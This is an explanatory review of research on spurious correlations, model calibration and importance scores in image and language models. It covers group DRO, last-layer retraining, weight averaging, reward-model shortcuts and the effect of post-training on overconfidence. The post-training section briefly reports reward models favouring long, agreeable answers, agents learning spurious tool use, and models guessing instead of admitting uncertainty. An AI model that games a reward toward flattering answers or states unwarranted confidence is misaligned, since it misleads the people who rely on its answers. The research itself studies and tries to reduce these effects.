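One study compared three ways of balancing classes: discarding examples from the larger class, drawing examples from the smaller class more often, and multiplying the loss on the smaller class. With the last two methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is about six and eight times as large as the other, respectively. The model probably memorised the few rare examples because it saw them repeatedly. Discarding data worked well on CelebA because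 it kept every example of blond men, a rare group. It did harm on Waterbirds, which has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, because equalising the classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

Larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable balancing method. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted their training data perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models were no more accurate on the worst group or were less accurate, especially on CivilComments. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment with balanced classes, size helped much more than in the original.

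These results depend more on the dataset than on whether it contains images or text. The collapse happened on one image dataset and one text dataset, both with very unequal classes. Larger models did much better on MultiNLI, which has equal classes and was too hard for any of the BERT models to fit perfectly.

The amount of pretraining data can matter more than model size. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned vision transformers on Waterbirds after pretraining on either 1.3 million or 12.8 million images.

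| Weights in the model | Worst group, 1.3 million images | Worst group, 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |

Increasing model size helped reliably only with the larger pretraining set. The developers of the two sets of models also altered the pretraining images differently, so the quantity of data may not fully explain the difference. Still, the interaction resembles the one in adversarial training, where larger image models gained more robustness when they also had more data. The effect of size on spurious correlations depends on largely the same conditions in vision and language, which favours the training-regime explanation.

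### Group DRO

The two best-known remedies both need someone to label at least some examples by group. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [ average of L(θ, x, y) over the examples in g ]

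During training, the program tracks each group's loss, raises the weight of groups with high losses, and updates the model on the weighted examples. As one group improves, another may then have the highest loss and receive more weight.

Group DRO has the same difficulty with large networks as fixed weights do. Once a network fits every training example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both close to zero, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO with standard settings left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. It helped more on Waterbirds, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

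They therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to penalise large weights a thousand to ten thousand times as strongly as usual. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. But for BERT on MultiNLI, stronger penalties left worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it. Stopping training early worked on all three datasets. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, while its average accuracy was one to three points lower than with ordinary training.

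The penalty's failure does separate the image and text experiments, but it is hard to attribute to text because the architectures also differed. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was a transformer. In both settings, group DRO needed a model that couldn't simply memorise the rare group.

Neither form of regularization is useful alone. Under ordinary training with early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7%. A network that can't fit all of its training data fails on the rare group first, unless the training objective prevents it.

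### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less compute, based on the finding that a network that relies on the background has usually learned to recognise the bird as well. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

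Their method, *last-layer retraining*, follows from this:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the final representation into a label, and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of examples that the network has not trained on, with equally many from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer on this set. Kirichenko and colleagues did so ten times, with different random selections, and averaged the results.

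Training then has to find weights that work when the background doesn't predict the class. The main training set doesn't need group labels, and fitting the last layer takes minutes. The table compares worst-group accuracy after each kind of training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
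| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Both remedies reduced errors in the worst group on all four datasets, but they helped more with images. They removed between two thirds and four fifths of those errors on the image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and between a quarter and just over a third on the two text datasets.

Part of this gap has little to do with shortcuts. MultiNLI is a harder task, and average accuracy after last-layer retraining was only 82.1%, so the worst group was about seven points below average. The worst group was 17 points below average on CivilComments, compared with one point on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. But the CivilComments figure is the lowest of 16 overlapping groups, while the other datasets have four or six groups, and the minimum of more numbers tends to be lower.

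The size of the gains on images is also less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on which baseline is used. Three research groups report worst-group accuracies of 39.5%, 60.0% and 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, while their figures for MultiNLI all lie between 65.7% and 67.5%. The gains on Waterbirds look three times as large when measured from the lowest baseline as from the highest.

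### Why retraining one layer works

Later researchers found that last-layer retraining could help even when the retraining examples were as unbalanced as the original training set. This was puzzling because the method was supposed to work by breaking the link between cue and label. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

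They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point, but none of the four datasets showed strong signs of it within the usual length of training. Collapse would have biased the original last layer towards the common groups, because they would have determined where that point lay. New examples would not have collapsed, so a new layer trained on them would have been less biased.

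They then varied the balance of groups in both the main training data and the data for the last layer, from one rare example per 20 common ones to equal numbers, while keeping the amounts of data fixed. Retraining the last layer generally helped only if its data were better balanced than the main training data, and did harm if they were less balanced. Earlier methods that succeeded without group labels had introduced some balance in other ways, such as giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong, many of which belong to rare groups.

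This account fits Waterbirds and CivilComments equally well. On both, the accuracy of a retrained model closely followed that of an ordinary model trained on data with the same balance (average correlation above 0.9). MultiNLI was the exception, since worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite work suggesting that the best mixture for MultiNLI has more examples from the common groups. Developers who apply the method to text should therefore test several mixtures rather than assume equal groups are best.

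### Averaging fine-tuned models

Researchers usually fine-tune a model several times with different random settings. For image classifiers, averaging the weights of these copies often produces a model at least as good as the originals. *Model soups* (2022) uses this averaging to raise accuracy.

A simple test shows whether averaging will work. Take two fine-tuned models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and build mixtures of them:

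θ_α = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

Then measure the loss of each mixture. The height of the barrier between the two models is the most by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (α · L(θ_A) + (1 − α) · L(θ_B)) ]

Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, which average 0.42. If the half-and-half mixture of the models has a loss of 0.41, there is no barrier at the midpoint. If its loss is 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.18, and the mixture is much worse than either model. Models with no barrier between them are said to lie in the same basin, by analogy with a landscape in which height represents loss.

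Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on image networks. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to read chest X-rays and to sort photographs and drawings. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them and made similar mistakes. Two networks trained without pretraining had clear barriers even when they started from the same random weights. Their weights also ended up much further apart, with a distance of 822 on clip art, against 178 for the pretrained pair.

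*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) found the opposite with BERT. Its models all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, some pairs of these models had large barriers between them.

The barriers separated models that relied on different shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues identified these models using HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to test for crude rules, such as assuming that sentence B follows from sentence A whenever it uses the same words. A model with this rule would accept "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". The researchers took the five models that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected to each other. There was a barrier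 between the groups, and it was visible on ordinary MNLI examples, where the models had similar scores.

Sorting the models by the barriers between them produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of grammar but tended to rely on a crude rule, accepting any sentence B that appeared as a phrase or clause within sentence A. On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the clusters again predicted which models could handle rearranged words. With longer training, the models at the center of the weaker cluster moved further into it.

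### Is this a real reversal?

The result for weight averaging did reverse between vision and language. Fine-tuned copies of an image model shared one loss basin, while fine-tuned copies of BERT could end up in different ones. Juneja and colleagues note that model soups, which average the weights of fine-tuned models, had also worked less well on text. Their clusters would explain why, since averaging models from two clusters can produce a model on the high-loss barrier between them.

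One proposed explanation is that image classifiers can get far by combining local textures and curves, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence, so there may be more distinct ways to approximate it. This would support the view that the form of the input explains the difference between image and language models. Another is that training on images is nearly linear early on, which may steer every run to the same basin.

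But the two experiments chose their models differently. Juneja and colleagues compared models from the two extremes of a test for shortcuts, while Neyshabur and colleagues compared separate runs without such a test. There may be image models that rely on backgrounds and others that rely on objects, with a loss barrier between them, and Juneja and colleagues propose looking for them. One could fine-tune a hundred copies of a pretrained network on Waterbirds, rank them by worst-group accuracy, and interpolate between the weights of the best and the worst. If a barrier appeared, the difference between the two results would be due more to how the models were chosen than to text versus images.

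The text result is also limited to one size of BERT on three classification tasks, and on one of those tasks, models outside the main cluster were extremely rare. Still, it shows that models with similar accuracy on familiar data can behave very differently on new data, which is an exception to the linear relation found in both fields.

### Shortcuts in post-training

Post-training gives chatbots new cues to exploit. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to earn high rewards. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models come to favour long answers and an overly agreeable tone. People often prefer such answers, so length and tone predict the training labels even though they don't make an answer good. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026)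 describes a remedy that resembles group balancing, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in features such as length to teach the reward model to ignore those differences.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added spurious cues to training data. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and wrong ones did not. They put the cue in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They then trained Llama models of three sizes, either to imitate correct answers or to prefer them to wrong ones.

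More contamination often lowered accuracy, but sometimes it made no difference or even helped. Models trained to imitate were better at answering questions about a document, scoring roughly 40% to 48% on several tasks against 30% to 34% for models trained on preferences, but preference training did better on arithmetic. These scores are weak evidence about shortcuts, because one method may suit a task better and there was no version of the data without the cue. The change in accuracy as contamination rose from 10% to 90% is more informative, and it followed no simple pattern.

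The evidence from reinforcement learning is clearer. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could call a search tool, and made a meaningless phrase in the prompt coincide with tasks that needed search. When the phrase accompanied search tasks at least 80% of the time, the agents learned to search whenever it appeared, even on mathematics problems. At 70% and below, this habit largely disappeared. Rewarding the agents for using a tool only when necessary removed the habit almost completely, with no loss of accuracy. The strength of the correlation also matters for image classifiers. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the share of Waterbirds images with a matching background from 50% to 95%, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8%. Nobody has shown that a threshold near 80% applies to other cues or to larger training runs.

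*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports an even stronger effect in a model that learned through reinforcement learning to rate the quality of images. Some of its training prompts contained a numerical hint that matched the human ratings. The model's ranking of the images had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking when the hints were accurate, and about zero when they were reversed. Hints had already influenced the model before this training. When the researchers trained it with random hints instead, switching from accurate to reversed hints changed the correlation by less than 0.01. As with last-layer retraining, breaking the link between cue and label in the training data was enough to remove the shortcut.

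### Size and data in vision-language models

In the largest recent test of how model size affects bias, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and classified each image by choosing the best-fitting description, without fine-tuning. They were tested on CelebA and on UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars despite misleading cues from the background and from an object beside the car, such as a cow.

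The table shows how closely each factor tracked performance, as a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Factor | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Large models are often trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Moving up one size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points. The individual UrbanCars results were erratic, with 12 gains and 13 losses, so they are stronger evidence that the effect of size is unreliable than that it is harmful.

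Data quality also mattered. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two sets of models also differed in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

Splitting the UrbanCars images by how many cues were misleading helps explain why size stopped helping. Larger models did better when both cues pointed to the right answer (a correlation of 0.52), but size made little difference when both pointed to the wrong one (0.16). The amount of training data mattered about equally in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps only when the context is reliable.

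## Do models' probabilities match how often they are right?

A model's mistakes do less damage if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, because someone can then check the answer. In 2017, image classifiers often stayed confident when they were wrong. Many newer image classifiers are much better calibrated, and so are base language models. But post-training usually makes language models overconfident.

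### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of miscalibration sorts a model's n predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin Bₘ, it compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size |Bₘ|:

expected calibration error = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions and three bins.

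| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 | 80% | 16 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 16 = 11.5 points, usually written as 11.5%. Subtracting overall accuracy (73%) from average confidence (80.5%) would give only 7.5 points, because the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, so the gaps partly cancel.

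The calibration error depends somewhat on how researchers choose the bins. A low error also doesn't guarantee that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 73%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the 27 mistakes. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, AUROC is 0.5.

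### Overconfident networks and a simple repair

Neural networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were not. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had a calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%.

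Calibration got worse as the researchers made networks deeper or wider, or weakened the penalty on large weights. They suggested a cause but did not claim to have proved it. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its probabilities from, say, 95% to 99%, but the extra confidence is unjustified on new images. In one training run, the loss on test images rose even as the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%.

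Their repair, *temperature scaling*, leaves the network as it is and adjusts only its output. A classifier computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

probability of label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two labels and scores of 4 and 0, the first label gets a probability of 98% when T = 1 and 88% when T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on data held back from training.

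| Data and network | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Bird photographs, ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles on 20 topics, text network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Film reviews, text network | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Reuters news, text network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Guo and colleagues had already found overconfidence in text networks, though these were older than BERT. They also tried fitting a separate temperature for each label. On image data, this worked no better than using a single temperature, because the networks were overconfident by about the same factor for every label and the fitted temperatures came out nearly equal.

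### Better calibration in newer models

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) compared BERT and RoBERTa with two older text networks, DA and the larger ESIM. They trained or fine-tuned each model on one dataset, then measured its calibration error on held-out examples from that dataset and on a harder dataset for the same task.

| Model | Sentence pairs: familiar | New | Paraphrases: familiar | New | Choosing the next sentence: familiar | New |
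|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 40.4% |
| ESIM | 1.3% | 12.8% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| BERT | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| RoBERTa | 1.9% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

On familiar data, ESIM was more accurate than DA but worse calibrated, the same pattern as in image classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa did not fit this pattern, since they are far larger and more accurate than ESIM but were better calibrated on two of the three tasks. They also differ from the older networks in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT is clearer evidence of that effect, because the two have the same size and general design but RoBERTa had more pretraining.

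All the models were worse calibrated on new data, and temperature scaling could not fully fix this. A temperature chosen on familiar data lowered BERT's calibration error to about 1% on that data, but left it at 12.8% on the new next-sentence task. The best temperature was 3.6 for that task and 1.0 for familiar data. *Label smoothing* trains a model to give the correct label 90% probability and share the rest among the other labels. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error on the new task from 11.9% to 2.1%, but raised it on the familiar task from 1.8% to 8.8%.

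Image classifiers had improved too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families. Several recent families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate on ImageNet and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within a family, larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated on images similar to their training data, but they were better calibrated on images that differed from it.

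Minderer and colleagues attribute differences in calibration to architecture, mainly by ruling out other causes. Changing the size of a convolutional model never gave it a vision transformer's combination of accuracy and calibration. More pretraining data didn't help either. After temperature scaling, one convolutional network had a calibration error of about 1.8% whether it had been pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, so the researchers suggest that the spatial assumptions built into convolutions may matter. They present this as speculation, and the study had no experiment that changed only the architecture.

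### Why base language models should be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why calibration appears in base models that nobody trained for it. They start from the general result that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple correction to its confidence would lower its cross-entropy.

Their example is a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. A correction could multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The favourite answer would then have 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%, and all the other answers together would rise from 30% to 40%. On the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, the loss goes up a little. On the other 40% it goes down:

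change in loss = 0.6 · log(0.7 / 0.6) − 0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

Training minimises this loss, so it should already have made easy improvements like this one. If it has made all of them, the model is calibrated.

A language model has an extra difficulty because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it may have to change the probability of starting with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do this, it must predict, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to mean Paris, though it doesn't have to predict whether Paris is correct.

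Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and simple corrections. The rest of the argument is that training finds every easy correction, and that correcting miscalibration is easy if the model can predict its own answers. They proved weaker versions of these two claims.

### Three predictions

Three predictions follow from the theory. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because it doesn't minimise cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

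To test these, they asked each model every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%, and they counted the model as right if the reference answer was Paris. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with about 0.5 to 70 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

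Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion weights did well. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of the same Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, and both were trained with cross-entropy. The third, which was also trained to prefer some answers to others, was much worse. This suggests that the training objective, rather than post-training in itself, worsens calibration.

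Step-by-step reasoning broke base models' calibration on mathematics by making them underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones. The model's confidence in the most common answer is 60%, but that answer is right. If this happens on most questions, accuracy will be far above confidence. Part of the miscalibration therefore comes from scoring the most common answer.

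Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a base model's answers would be distributed. The models whose answers the add-on predicted best were the best calibrated. This is good evidence for the theory, though it comes from one family of models and one set of arithmetic problems. The theory applies only to questions resembling the training data, so the researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

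### Why were image classifiers overconfident?

The overconfident image classifiers of 2017 also trained on cross-entropy, which seems to contradict the theory. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains the apparent contradiction by distinguishing training loss from loss on new data. Training removes easy ways to lower the loss only on the data it uses, while calibration depends on new data. The image classifiers trained on small datasets until they fitted them perfectly, so their training loss was much lower than their loss on new images. Large language models typically see most of their text once, which keeps the two losses close.

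Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers track loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers track the share of wrong labels instead, and often continue training while held-out loss rises, as in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run. Temperature scaling, one of the simple corrections in the theory, fits this account well. It worked because training had left an easy way to reduce the networks' loss on new images.

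Training with cross-entropy doesn't ensure that a model's probabilities match how often it is right if the model can't represent the correction its probabilities need. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, with measurements spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 3 for the other. Between −1 and 1, both classes are equally likely. But logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gives the second class a probability above 50% for measurements just above zero. Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid this problem.

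The loss account is hard to reconcile completely with Minderer and colleagues' results. They found that pretraining on more images had no consistent effect on calibration, though it might be expected to help if fitting a small dataset causes overconfidence. It may not help if the network then overfits ImageNet during fine-tuning. Some of their comparisons were also made after temperature scaling, which removes the average overconfidence that the loss account explains. Architecture may explain part of what remains. A direct test would compare the calibration of an image classifier saved when its loss on new images is lowest with that of the same classifier at the end of training. If the loss account is right, training a small language model for many passes over the same text should also make it overconfident.

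Whether models are overconfident therefore depends on largely the same condition in both fields. Models are well calibrated when training has kept their cross-entropy low on data like the test data. This supports the training-regime explanation and a shared mechanism behind it.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of post-training and the chat template separately, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. Across six models, post-training raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7. The chat template added 2.7 points of calibration error. The increase from post-training ranged from 2.2 points for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to 32.2 for the smallest Gemma 3.

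The researchers then showed assistants a question with one of its four options as the answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer as the assistant's own half the time and as the user's the other half. The assistants were 16 to 27 points more confident on average when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting it as the user's cut calibration error by 10 to 26 points without any training. But three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every answer would seem to help on this test. Presenting answers as the user's might help less with the answers an assistant chooses, since most of those are right.

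In the same experiments, calibration error depended heavily on how researchers measured confidence. The base version of the smallest Gemma 3 had an error of 6.2% when they used the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, and 45.6% when they asked it to state a percentage for each option. The claim that base models are well calibrated therefore applies to their probabilities, not to the confidence they state when asked.

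### How rewards cause overconfidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Suppose a model's best information gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If it always answers A, this rises to 60%. The reward therefore favours always answering A. If the model learns to do this, measuring its confidence in A by repeated sampling will give 100%.

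Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument formally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They go too far in saying that the best strategy must put all its probability on a single response, because spreading it over several correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward doesn't encourage a model to match its probabilities to how often it is right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from 88% to over 98%, and it became more overconfident even though its reasoning improved.

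### Repairs beyond temperature scaling

One temperature may not suit every kind of question a chatbot has to handle. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on post-trained models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. For a Llama-based model, the calibration error was 17.8% without any correction. It fell to 2.2% with a temperature chosen on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test, but rose to 25.1% with one chosen on general instructions.

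They instead fine-tune the model while adjusting its scores to make its predictions less concentrated. The training used no multiple-choice questions. It reduced the Llama-based model's calibration error to 10.5% and lowered its accuracy by about two points. A Mistral model's calibration error fell from 33.5% to 8.2%, but its accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. When examples of the target task were available, ordinary temperature scaling still gave better calibration on all four models tested.

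Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for accuracy in doing so. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a common reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

The average squared penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 60% lowers it to 0.24, the minimum possible.

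Ma and colleagues argue that adding a correctness reward and a calibration reward together lowers accuracy, because in an overconfident model the changes that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration. They apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. On five mathematics tests, this cut Qwen3-8B's average calibration error from 43.5% to 12.8%, with about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning.

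In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. They trained two models on mathematics only, then tested them on both mathematics and other subjects. The table gives the calibration error of the larger model, which has 30 billion weights.

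| Test | Reward for correctness only | Plus one stated confidence | Plus confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 40.0% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 41.8% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 94.2% | 43.7% | 39.9% |

The mathematics figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report. But the improvements on other subjects are large and do not have this problem. Adding a single confidence reward hardly reduced accuracy on mathematics, which suggests that the conflict Ma and colleagues describe does not always lower accuracy much. On the science questions, though, accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 59.9% with the correctness reward alone. Asking for confidence twice kept accuracy at 58.0%.

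All the versions answered only about 5% of the hard factual questions correctly, so even the best-calibrated ones reported far too much confidence. Learning to judge its own mathematics evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise which obscure facts it doesn't know. A low calibration error can also be misleading. In the same study, a method that asked for confidence only before reasoning had an error of just 2.3% on mathematics, but it gave nearly every answer the same confidence and its AUROC was 0.51.

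More recent work tries to make such training more effective. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models initially state a narrow range of confidences, which leaves reinforcement learning little variety to reward. Fine-tuning them to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence stated during the reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a separate output that gradient descent can train directly, because rewarding written numbers gives a noisier training signal. It reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

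Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, leave the model unchanged and pool its answers to several wordings of the same question, because a model may be sure of its answer to one wording but answer another differently. They report better calibration, but they mean a higher AUROC, so their results can't be compared with the calibration errors above.

### Guessing is a different measure

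Developers of the leading models rarely publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures. They also note that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing on these benchmarks can raise a model's score but never lower it.

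The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this guessing with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always admits when it doesn't know to 100% for one that always guesses.

The hallucination rate reflects how readily a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong, but it does not measure calibration. A model that answered every question with 40% confidence and was right 40% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its hallucination rate would be 100%.

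## Do importance scores show what a model relied on?

If a classifier labels a photograph "waterbird", importance scores for its pixels should show whether the label depended on the bird or on the water behind it. Researchers call the scores *faithful* if they accurately reflect what the model used. In 2018, two experiments suggested that many popular scores for images are not faithful. The same kinds of score often do better on text, but results vary with the task, the model and the test.

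### Scoring a pixel and a token

The simplest importance score is a gradient, much like the one an attacker calculates. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, the importance of pixel value xᵢ is

∂S/∂xᵢ

For a network that computes S = 3x₁ − x₂, the importance scores of x₁ and x₂ are 3 and −1. A common variant, *input times gradient*, multiplies each score by the value of its input, xᵢ.

A gradient can be close to zero when the network is already sure of its answer, even if the pixel mattered. *Integrated gradients* therefore averages over many inputs between an empty baseline b, such as a black picture, and the real input:

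(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

A token has one gradient for each number in its embedding, and researchers have to reduce these gradients to a single score. Suppose the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradients are (0.5, 1). The length of the gradient vector is √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12, so the token looks important. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding value and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the token looks irrelevant.

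### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on an ImageNet classifier. They replaced its weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the importance maps before and after.

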